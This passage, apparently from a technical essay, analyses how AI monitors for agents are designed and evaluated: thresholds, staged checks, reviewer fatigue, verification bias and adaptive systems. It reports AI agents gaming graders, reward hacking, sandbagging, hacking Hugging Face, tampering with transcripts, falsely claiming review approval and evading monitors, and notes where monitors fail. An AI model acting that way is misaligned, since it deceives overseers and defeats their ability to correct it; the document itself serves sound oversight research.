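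The overseer from the section on costs, with a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 100, did best with a threshold of 1.00 when working alone. It caught 84% of bad outputs and rejected 16% of good ones, at a total cost of about 31,600 for 100,000 outputs. If it can instead escalate to a perfect check that costs 0.1, each false alarm costs a tenth as much, and its best threshold falls to −0.16. It then catches 98.4% of bad outputs and escalates 56% of good ones. Even with that many escalations, the total cost falls to about 7,200, most of it for the checks.

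Nobody corrects the last stage's false alarms, so each one does the full harm of a false rejection. In this example, the last stage should act when an output has more than about a 1% chance of being bad, whereas the first should escalate at 0.1%. If the last stage closes user accounts or stops an agent's whole session, its false alarms do more harm and its threshold should be higher still. However, the outputs that reach the last stage are more likely than average to be bad, so somewhat less evidence from that stage is enough to reach a given probability.

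Misses also accumulate along a chain. If four stages each catch 95% of the bad outputs that reach them, the chain catches only 81%. If each catches 99%, the chain catches 96%. The false-alarm rate falls much faster than the catch rate. If each of the four stages flags 5% of the good outputs it sees, all four flag only about six good outputs in a million. The early stages of a long chain can therefore have high false-alarm rates, but their miss rates must be very low.

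### Two monitors, two ways to combine them

Suppose monitor A catches 95% of bad outputs and flags 5% of good ones, while monitor B catches 90% and flags 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, given whether an output is good or bad.

If the overseer rejects an output only when both monitors flag it, it catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of bad outputs and rejects 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of good ones. If it rejects an output when either monitor flags it, it misses a bad output only when both monitors do, so it catches 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5% of them. It accepts a good output only when both monitors pass it, so it rejects 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% of good ones. The costs in the table are for 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of them bad, and exclude the cost of running the monitors.

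| Rule | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Precision | Cost at a ratio of 10 | Cost at a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 5% | 16% | 5,450 | 9,950 |
| B alone | 90% | 2% | 31% | 2,980 | 11,980 |
| Both must flag | 85.5% | 0.1% | 90% | 1,550 | 14,600 |
| Either may flag | 99.5% | 6.9% | 13% | 6,880 | 7,330 |

Requiring both flags is best at cost ratios up to about 42, and acting on either flag is best above about 51. Between those values, using B alone is best.

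Both combinations discriminate better than either monitor alone. A and B each have a d′ of about 3.3, while the combined rules have a d′ of about 4.1. The overseer could do better still by adding the suspicion scores instead of combining the verdicts. Under the bell-curve model, the best combination of the scores would have a d′ of about 4.7, because a verdict doesn't show whether an output barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it.

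The two rules require very different amounts of computation. B only has to run on the outputs A flagged (5.9% here) when both must flag, but on all the outputs A passed (94.1%) when either may flag. Staged monitoring therefore usually uses the both-must-flag rule, which saves computation but is less sound.

Lower thresholds can recover most of that soundness. Under the same model, A could catch 99% of bad outputs while flagging 17% of good ones, and B could catch 97% while flagging 7%. Requiring both flags for rejection would then catch 96% of bad outputs and reject 1.2% of good ones. At a cost ratio of 100, the cost is about 5,200, which is lower than for any rule in the table, and B has to check only 18% of outputs.

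Shared errors, which are common among AI judges, could change the 0.1% figure the most. If B's false alarms all fell on outputs that A had also flagged by mistake, requiring both flags would reject 2% of good outputs instead of 0.1%. The pair would still catch between 85% and 90% of bad outputs, however much A's and B's misses overlapped.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI uses a staged system to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company. In its description of October 29, 2026, layer 0 is activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People respond to whatever is left.

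A company that runs a system like this could also pass on a random sample, say 5%, of the activity that its probes don't flag, mainly to estimate how much the probes miss. The sample would catch few additional problems. If the probes caught 95% of misbehaviour, a random 5% of the remainder would raise the total to 95.25%. But the sample could easily make up most of the next layer's work. If the probes flagged 2% of activity, the sample would add another 4.9%, so about 70% of the activity passed on would come from the sample.

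The clearest published figures on how many alerts a monitor raises come from an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort to review its internal coding agents. Over five months, the monitor analysed tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did on a task. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, which called for human review, and none set off the highest-level alert. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the monitor.

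Fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 therefore reached a person. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised at least 100,000 false alarms on the same traffic. OpenAI's final threshold was clearly high, as it should be for a stage that uses people's time. But we can't tell from the number of alerts whether it was too high, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would also have sent few.

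The last stage of an investigation can be very expensive. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and an unsanctioned message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR had AI systems do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them. During the work, METR's processing limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR still had doubts about whether its AI assistants were reporting accurately.

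Dividing the whole bill among the transcripts gives about $300 each. At that price, reading the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic covered in a recent investigation of security incidents would cost nearly $150 billion. Most of those transcripts were probably much shorter, but even at a thousandth of the price, reading them all would cost about $150 million.

### What a cheap first stage saves

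The running cost of a staged system is the cost of the first stage, plus the cost of each later stage multiplied by the share of outputs that reach it. If the first stage costs c₁ per output and passes on a share f₁, and the second costs c₂ and passes on a share f₂ of what it sees, then:

cost per output = c₁ + f₁ × c₂ + f₁ × f₂ × c₃ + …

The first stage must use little compute because it is the only one that runs on all traffic. Activation probes suit this role because they read activations the monitored model has already computed. The January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, puts the extra compute they need near zero. A language model used as a classifier may double the compute needed for each answer if it is about as capable as the model it checks. If a probe passed 10% of traffic to such a classifier, monitoring would add about 10% to the average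 compute per answer instead of 100%.

The digest discusses Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's 2026 work on defending its models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model. It concludes that combining probes with classifiers can greatly reduce the cost of monitoring while making fewer errors. Both are possible with the two monitors above because the second stage clears most of the first stage's false alarms and runs on so little of the traffic that a company can afford a stronger monitor there.

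A small false-rejection rate still affects many people. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the test described earlier, a rate of 4,000 per million. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new safety controls at 20% during development. A company that spends a fifth more on computing has a strong reason to raise its first-stage threshold, because that cuts the bill immediately and the additional misses go unnoticed.

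Screening reduces the second stage's work much less if misbehaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by stealing the answer key. The definition is broad, since it seems to include models that reason about hidden tests or copy a remembered solution. But even at the low end of that range, a perfect first stage would have to pass on at least half of all attempts, so it could cut the second stage's work by at most half, compared with 99% if the base rate were 1%.

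Goodfire proposes using probes to monitor every training run in real time, and calls review by a second language model slow and prohibitively expensive at that scale. Its researchers compared a model's average activations on simple coding examples made for the purpose, and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. Internet text that strongly activates this direction includes a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests and little else. A flag from the probe could pause a run while the hack is in progress. When most attempts at a task are hacks, the flags may be more useful taken together, as a sign that the task is impossible or its grading is broken. Developers can then repair the task instead of judging each attempt.

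The probes also caught cases of reward hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. If a company used such a monitor as the second check and acted only when both checks flagged a case, it would miss these cases too. Escalation depends on the next check having better evidence, and a more expensive model that reads only the transcript may have worse evidence than a probe. A case that a probe flags and a text-reading model clears should probably go to an investigator who can examine other evidence, such as the files the agent changed.

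### When the reviewer gets tired

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for each further check, but the penalty varies when a person does the checking, because each case they read leaves less attention for the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the study of 125 agent actions mentioned earlier, models how this affects an automated guard that either allows an action or escalates it to a person.

The study's first analysis leaves out fatigue. It labels 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The penalty is 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. When Claude Haiku scored the unclear actions, escalating everything gave the lowest penalty. When the stronger Claude Sonnet scored them, the guard could allow a few actions by itself. The 50-to-1 ratio is the study's own choice, and a lower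 one would have favoured fewer escalations.

The study then adds a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to some capacity C. Beyond that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore reaches the floor by the 65th case. Dangerous actions can now get through either because the guard allows them or because the tired reviewer approves them.

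| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions escalated at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything lets more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Escalating an action can cause mistakes later in the queue, so the range of cases worth escalating should narrow as the queue grows.

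This study is a simulation, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The curve is not fitted to data from real people, who also make mistakes when fresh and recover when they rest. The actions come from a small set weighted towards hard cases, and one person judged which were dangerous. The study presents the shape of the curve, not the percentages, as its finding.

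The order of the queue matters too. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through it, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones. The miss rate in the simulation was 57%, which implies that more of them came late, when the reviewer was tired. Where actions can wait, showing the reviewer the most suspicious ones first would catch more dangerous actions with the same number of reviews.

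Adding reviewers helps more than adjusting the threshold. Raising review capacity from 25 to 50 actions cuts the danger let through at the best threshold from 42% to 22%. In this model, five reviewers who can each read 25 actions could read all 125 and miss nothing, so escalating everything is harmful only when there are too few reviewers.

OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about seven a day, below even the smallest capacity in the simulation. People who read so few are unlikely to tire in this way, but they may still miss real misbehaviour if they have learned to expect none.

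## How the error rates are measured

To measure how often a monitor misses bad outputs or raises false alarms, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with a reference standard, the best available judgment of whether each output was bad.

Medical researchers have long evaluated diagnostic tests this way and have agreed on how to report and judge the results. STARD, revised in 2015, is a checklist of 30 items that authors should report. QUADAS-2, from 2011, is a set of questions reviewers use to judge a study's risk of bias. The table adapts the most relevant questions to AI monitors.

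| Question about a medical test | Question about an AI monitor | Result if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the patients resemble those who will take the test in practice? | Do the test cases resemble the monitor's real traffic? | Spectrum bias |
| Did the researchers fix the threshold beforehand? | Did the evaluator choose the flagging threshold on separate data? | Error rates that look too low |
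| Did every patient get the reference standard? | Did anyone review outputs that the monitor passed? | Verification bias |
| Did the people applying the reference standard work without seeing the test result? | Did reviewers judge outputs without seeing the monitor's verdict? | A reference standard that copies the monitor's mistakes |
| Is the reference standard itself reliable? | Can the reviewers tell bad outputs from good ones? | Error rates that are wrong in either direction |

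### Fixing the monitor before the test

An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that suits those particular cases. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, avoided this by using the same threshold for every monitor. They combined parts of eleven public datasets on reward hacking and used six language models as monitors to judge 5,021 responses from six of those datasets. Each monitor gave a probability from 0 to 100 that a response was reward hacking, and the threshold was 50.

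Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano tends to give higher scores, so a threshold of 50 is stricter for it than for Gemini. Changing the threshold would solve only part of the problem, because GPT-5 Nano is also worse at distinguishing clean responses from others, with an AUROC of 0.82 against Gemini's 0.96. A company should choose its monitor's threshold on one set of outputs, then measure the error rates on another set without changing the threshold.

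The monitor's input has to stay the same too. When Quan and colleagues removed the thinking from the input, AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for one small Qwen model and fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for a stronger one.

STARD also includes results that researchers couldn't classify. Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 to audit agent transcripts, but both models refused. Hall and Thompson suspect another prompt would have worked, but they kept the original so they could compare their results with METR's. When a monitor is in use, each refusal has to count as either a flag or a pass, so an evaluation should count refusals the same way.

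### Attacks that are too easy to catch

Spectrum bias, which Metz warned about in medicine, arises when the cases in a study are easier or harder than those in practice. In AI monitoring, the usual worry is that the test attacks are too obvious.

Hall and Thompson describe an obvious case of cheating. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to build a system for solving a programming contest problem. The model changed the function that graded its work so that every submission passed, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept the result. Every AI auditor caught this. An auditor that does well on such cases may still miss cheating by a model that doesn't write down what it is doing.

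RH-Detect shows how much measured error rates can depend on the choice of cases. Two of its datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools, which a company monitoring its agents would have to check. On these, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their detection rates for reward hacking were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. MALT makes up only about 8% of the responses, so poor results there have little effect on the overall score. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in their tasks, length and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause of the gap.

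Gemini's accuracy also depended on the kind of cheating. It was right in 99.7% of cases where a model tampered with the code that computes its reward, but in only 67% of cases where a model manipulated the testing environment, for example by changing a time limit. The 67% figure comes from at most 43 cases.

Quan and colleagues also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. QUADAS reviewers would ask whether this exclusion was appropriate, because long transcripts are probably harder to monitor. Many of the transcripts in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack were millions of tokens long.

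*All Monitoring Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to make test cases more realistic. Apollo collects real sessions of coding agents and inserts failures based on a library of more than 40 descriptions. Some descriptions come from real incidents and others from theoretical concerns, such as an AI system that schemes against its developers. The harmless parts of each session are therefore real, but the inserted failures are only as subtle as the library and the model writing them allow.

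### Misses that nobody looks for

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines which cases get checked against the reference standard. AI companies create this bias by default if people read only what the monitor flags.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 outputs. The monitor flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 300 of those are bad. If nobody reads anything else, the company knows of no misses, and the monitor's soundness appears to be 100%. The company then reviews a random 5% of the 999,000 unflagged outputs and finds 2 more bad ones. Each output in the sample represents 20, so the monitor has missed an estimated 40:

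soundness ≈ 300 / (300 + 2/0.05) = 300/340 = 88%

This estimate depends heavily on chance, because the sample contained only two misses. At 95% confidence, a count of two is consistent with an expected count between 0.24 and 7.2, so the monitor may have missed from about 5 to 144 bad outputs. Its soundness is therefore between roughly 68% and 98%. Reviewing the sample at five minutes per output would take more than 4,000 hours.

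Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on outputs just below the threshold, but this may not raise the lower limit on soundness, which depends mostly on how many of the least suspicious outputs they read. Suppose 30 of the 40 misses are among the 20,000 most suspicious unflagged outputs. Reviewers could read all of those and spend the rest of their time on a random 3% of the remaining 979,000. They would find 30 misses instead of 2, which would help developers improve the monitor. But if they found nothing in the 3% sample, up to about 120 misses could still be hidden among the 979,000, and the lower limit on soundness would be about 67%, no better than before.

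Testing a monitor on past incidents is still subject to verification bias, because past incidents are the ones somebody noticed. Suppose half of all bad actions are obvious and half are subtle. Employees notice only the obvious ones, while the monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The monitor would then catch 100% of the incidents employees noticed but only 60% of all bad actions.

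### When the reference standard is wrong

When bad outputs are rare, a few mistakes by reviewers can make a good monitor look poor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad. The reviewers recognise all 100 but wrongly label 1% of the good outputs as bad, which adds 99. A perfect monitor would flag only 100 of the 199 outputs labelled bad, so its measured soundness would be about 50%.

Human reviewers can be much less reliable than that. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged research projects and 31% of honest ones. If half of a set of projects were sabotaged and these auditors' judgments were the reference standard, a perfect monitor would appear to have a soundness of 62% and a completeness of 58%.

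Shenoy and colleagues could measure the auditors' mistakes because they knew which projects contained sabotage and how it worked. They also scored whether auditors could identify the 33 sabotage mechanisms, giving half credit for partial answers. Humans with AI assistance scored 21.9%, GPT-6 Astra 32.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 37.1%. Astra had a higher AUROC than Fable for telling sabotaged projects from honest ones (0.743 against 0.731), and both models did better than the humans. If human verdicts had been the reference standard, some of the models' correct answers would have counted as errors.

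A reference standard can also make a monitor look better than it is. If the reviewers and the monitor miss the same 20% of bad outputs, the monitor will seem to catch everything. This could easily happen when an AI model supplies the reference standard, because AI judges make many of the same errors. METR warned of a related problem in its Hugging Face report, which Hall and Thompson quote. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that helped METR analyse the transcripts, often "uncritically" took on the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

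Evaluators sometimes try to correct a reference standard by rechecking only the cases where it disagrees with the monitor. Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis and warn that it is biased. Rechecking can turn the monitor's apparent errors into correct verdicts, but nobody rechecks the cases where the monitor and the reference standard were both wrong. The monitor's measured accuracy can therefore only stay the same or go up.

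It is better to make the reference standard stronger than the monitor from the start. When Apollo inserts a failure, it knows where the failure is, although it calls the resulting labels only approximate. Apollo also notes that a labelling system can use far more time and computing power than a deployed monitor, for instance by combining many monitors or using tools to verify individual claims.

### How many test cases are enough

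Suppose a monitor misses none of n bad outputs in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^n. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to false alarms, and gives the limit of about 0.4% mentioned earlier for a classifier that flagged none of 825 harmless sessions.

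Any misses in the test increase the number of cases needed:

| Misses found | Bad cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Bad cases needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Companies rarely have that many real cases. In the sampling example, about 340 of a million outputs were bad, so finding 3,000 bad outputs would mean reviewing nearly 9 million. The 83% detection rate of Claude Code's classifier is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 70% to 91%.

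Developers can generate thousands of synthetic attacks, but these may not be independent. If a company writes 75 variations on each of 40 attacks, a monitor that misses one variation is likely to miss others of the same attack. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula that Kohli used to count effective votes. With 75 variations per attack and a correlation of 0.2 between them, 3,000 cases give about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 74 × 0.2), or about 190, independent cases. If the monitor missed none, its miss rate could still be as high as 1.6%. This limit applies only to attacks like the 40 that the company thought of.

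### Estimating a base rate with an imperfect auditor

In November 2026, news reports such as OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* described AI auditors that caught about 98% of reward hacking. The reports were based on a study that Hall and Thompson published that October. The study used MALT, METR's collection of transcripts of AI agents working on test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

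At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure is harder to apply to real agents because researchers typically produce such cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

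OpenTools gives 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5% would produce this precision if about 3.3% of transcripts contained reward hacking. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

A detector can be good at the second task and bad at the first because its false alarms can be subtracted from a total without anyone knowing which alarms they were. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for doing this. If q is the share of outputs that the detector flags, the base rate is:

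π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose an auditor with the rates above flags 8,069 of 100,000 transcripts. The formula gives (0.08069 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05) = 3.3%, or about 3,300 cases of reward hacking, even though most of the flags are false.

The estimate is only as good as the error rates in the formula, and for rare behaviour the false-positive rate matters most. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real sessions of coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Zhang found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of sessions and severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In some of these sessions, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. Suppose that 2% were the raw share flagged by a judge that catches 80% of such cases. The true base rate would then depend on the judge's false-positive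 rate:

| Judge's false-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0% |

With 8,600 sessions, chance would move the flagged share only between about 1.7% and 2.3%. The judge's false-positive rate would be much more uncertain. If the judge wrongly flagged 3 of 300 clean sessions in a test, its true false-positive rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%, and the base rate from zero to about 2.3%. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the formula gives a negative base rate, which is usually reported as zero. People could also read the roughly 170 flagged sessions for each behaviour, which would remove most of the false positives but wouldn't find any sessions the judge missed.

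### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the research organisation's 2026 winter fellowship, examined how AI companies test the monitors of their own agents. In offline monitoring, a monitor reads the record of an agent's actions after they happen, and people review the records it flags. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take.

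GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published figures how well either company's monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and the company doesn't report how many attacks reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. It would also be weak if employees had flagged few transcripts. With 20, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above about 15%, even if those 20 were typical of all misbehaviour.

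GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to human review;
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that companies fear, because otherwise the second and third figures reveal little.

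Multiplying the first three shares gives the share of attacks caught. If a company monitored 90% of its agents' activity, sent 90% of the attacks in that activity to reviewers, and its reviewers recognised 51% of those, as the human auditors in the sabotage study did, it would catch 41% of attacks. If it published only the second figure, it would seem to catch 90%. The time to detection matters because offline monitoring can't stop an action that has already happened.

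Independent evaluators could check some of these figures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that such evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about the companies' monitors. For example, they could test claims that the monitors cover every internal use of the companies' agents and would detect an agent operating outside company control. The evaluators would also test whether the monitors can be trusted, since companies often build them from their own internal models.

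In October 2026, OpenAI listed several ways it evaluates its monitoring system: tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only those that somebody noticed. The company can run as many simulated attacks as it wants, but they may be too obvious. An audit of traffic can find misses that nobody suspected, provided it includes activity the monitors didn't flag.

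OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses where fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits of its models each fall short. For fixed tests, it raises external validity, which is whether results hold outside the test, and the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaved well only during tests, any error rate measured in those tests would be misleading.

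### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use ranking to choose a threshold that keeps one error rate at or below a chosen limit, however poor the monitor is. Suppose an evaluator has suspicion scores for n outputs known to be bad and wants to miss at most a share α of future ones. The evaluator sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. If a new bad output comes from the same source and no scores are tied, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores below the threshold and is missed is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

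The guarantee holds even if the monitor's scores don't follow a bell curve and the monitor is poor at telling good outputs from bad ones. With a poor monitor, the evaluator sets a low threshold, and the monitor rejects most good outputs. To limit misses to 0.1%, the evaluator needs at least 999 bad outputs and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them.

The conformal method needs only 999 bad outputs, fewer than the 3,000 that the rule of three requires, because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over the sets of 999 bad outputs that the evaluator might have collected. For any one set, there is about a 37% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold's miss rate is at most 0.1% still needs about 3,000 cases.

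False alarms also add up over an AI agent's many steps, as in the earlier example of Claude Code's classifier. E-processes control the error rate over the whole run. They work like the evidence value in the reviews by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, which doesn't grow on average if the claim is false.

E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies e-processes to AI agents. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step of a run. E-valuator uses past runs to estimate how much more likely each score is in a failing run than in a successful one, and multiplies these ratios as the run continues to get an evidence value. If the ratios were estimated correctly, this value wouldn't grow on average in a successful run, and it would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the run lasted. For example, if the first three steps have ratios of 3, 2 and 4, the evidence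 value is 24, so the system can stop the agent after the third step.

This limits false alarms but not misses, because a failing run whose steps all look normal may never reach 20. The evaluator could instead require strong evidence that a run is good before accepting it. That would limit false acceptances, but it would need a reliable model of how bad runs score.

Both methods assume that the calibration data resemble deployment. Small errors can compound in an e-process. If each estimated ratio were 5% too high, the product would pass 20 after 62 steps that provided no real evidence. A conformal threshold also fails if the traffic changes. For the simple hijacking detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested, a threshold calibrated on ordinary harmless sessions would produce about three times as many false alarms on the harder ones.

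A company can check part of this assumption on its own traffic. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the monitor should flag a share of outputs close to the false-alarm rate it was calibrated for. Misses are harder to check, because real bad outputs are scarce and the ones the monitor misses are the hardest to find. A guarantee about misses therefore usually depends on how closely synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

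## Systems that adapt to the check

An AI system may change in response to a check, so its future outputs may not resemble its past ones. Doctors usually don't have this problem, because a tumour doesn't change when a hospital buys a better scanner. An AI system may change because developers trained it on the check's verdicts, or because it takes the check into account when it decides what to do. If bad outputs often pass and earn a reward, the system may produce more of them, which raises the base rate. It may also produce bad outputs that look more like good ones, which changes the suspicion scores and lowers d′. Goodfire notes that models involved in the Hugging Face hack tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are the evidence a monitor would score.

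### Average and worst-case soundness

Suppose an evaluator tests an overseer on 1,000 bad outputs of three kinds:

| Kind of bad output | Number in the test | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Careless bugs | 600 | 95% |
| False claims of success | 300 | 90% |
| Subtle sabotage | 100 | 20% |

The average soundness is 86%. This is a fair estimate for a system that makes these errors in the same proportions, but soundness is only 20% against a system that commits only subtle sabotage. Worst-case soundness is the overseer's rejection rate against the system's most successful available strategy. Here it is at most 20%, and lower if some untested strategy works better than subtle sabotage.

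Searching for a verifier's weaknesses can only lower the estimate of its worst-case soundness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one, researchers retrained AI judges on inputs that had fooled them. Models trained on the retrained judges' verdicts no longer collapsed, but a fresh search still found inputs that fooled those judges 9% to 31% of the time.

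A guarantee requires a limit that holds for every strategy, such as the one Zhang and colleagues get by checking a timetable's requirements at random. Such a limit needs no calibration data, but someone has to justify it separately for each kind of task. It is hard to see what the limit would be for a research report.

Even perfect soundness applies only to the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the debate protocol in which one debater states probabilities and the other can challenge them. The rules tolerate small inaccuracies, so a debater can alter its probabilities slightly without losing. Holland and colleagues show that these alterations can convey information about an unrelated matter, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could therefore influence what the judge learns while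 the verdict stays correct. They propose testing for persistent deviations over several rounds, which gives debaters less room to do this but makes more work for the verifier.

### Selection among many attempts

Bad outputs can adapt to a check even if no system is trying to fool it. Suppose a model attempts a task repeatedly and submits the first answer that a verifier accepts. If p is the share of attempts that are right, r the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

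accuracy among accepted answers = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 10%, r = 90% and f = 5%, the verifier accepts 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones per 1,000 attempts, so 67% of accepted answers are right. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't change this percentage:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
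| 1 | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 0.1% |

The verifier rejects 95% of wrong answers regardless of how many attempts the model gets, but with 50 attempts per task, a third of tasks end in a wrong submission. On a task the model can never solve, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of getting a wrong answer past the verifier.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan drew attention to this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), when many researchers hoped that repeated attempts would let weak models match strong ones. They let models retry programming problems until a program passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much larger set. They gave one point for a correct program and deducted up to eight for a faulty one that had passed the limited set. With a penalty for faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even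 ignoring the cost of computing, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones. For some weak models, the best number was zero. In the example above, submitting accepted answers is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than twice the reward for a right one.

A stricter threshold can raise the ceiling on accuracy, because the odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by r/f, and r/f usually grows as the verifier becomes stricter. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the final limit depends on the value r/f approaches when the verifier accepts almost nothing. The judges on the panel described earlier all accept the same 5% of bad outputs, so r/f can never exceed 20. With p = 10%, at most 69% of accepted answers would be right, however strict the panel became.

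Dorner and colleagues also prove that results from a few attempts per question can't reveal this limit. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, a small and a larger verifier performed equally well when the generator made few attempts, but differently when it made more. An evaluator who tests a verifier on a few attempts per question may therefore learn little about how it performs when selecting from many.

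### Stronger models and fixed tests

The false-acceptance rate f also depends on which model writes the answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on the same programming tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If a company upgraded from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o and kept the same tests, the tests' soundness would fall from 98.5% to 69%.

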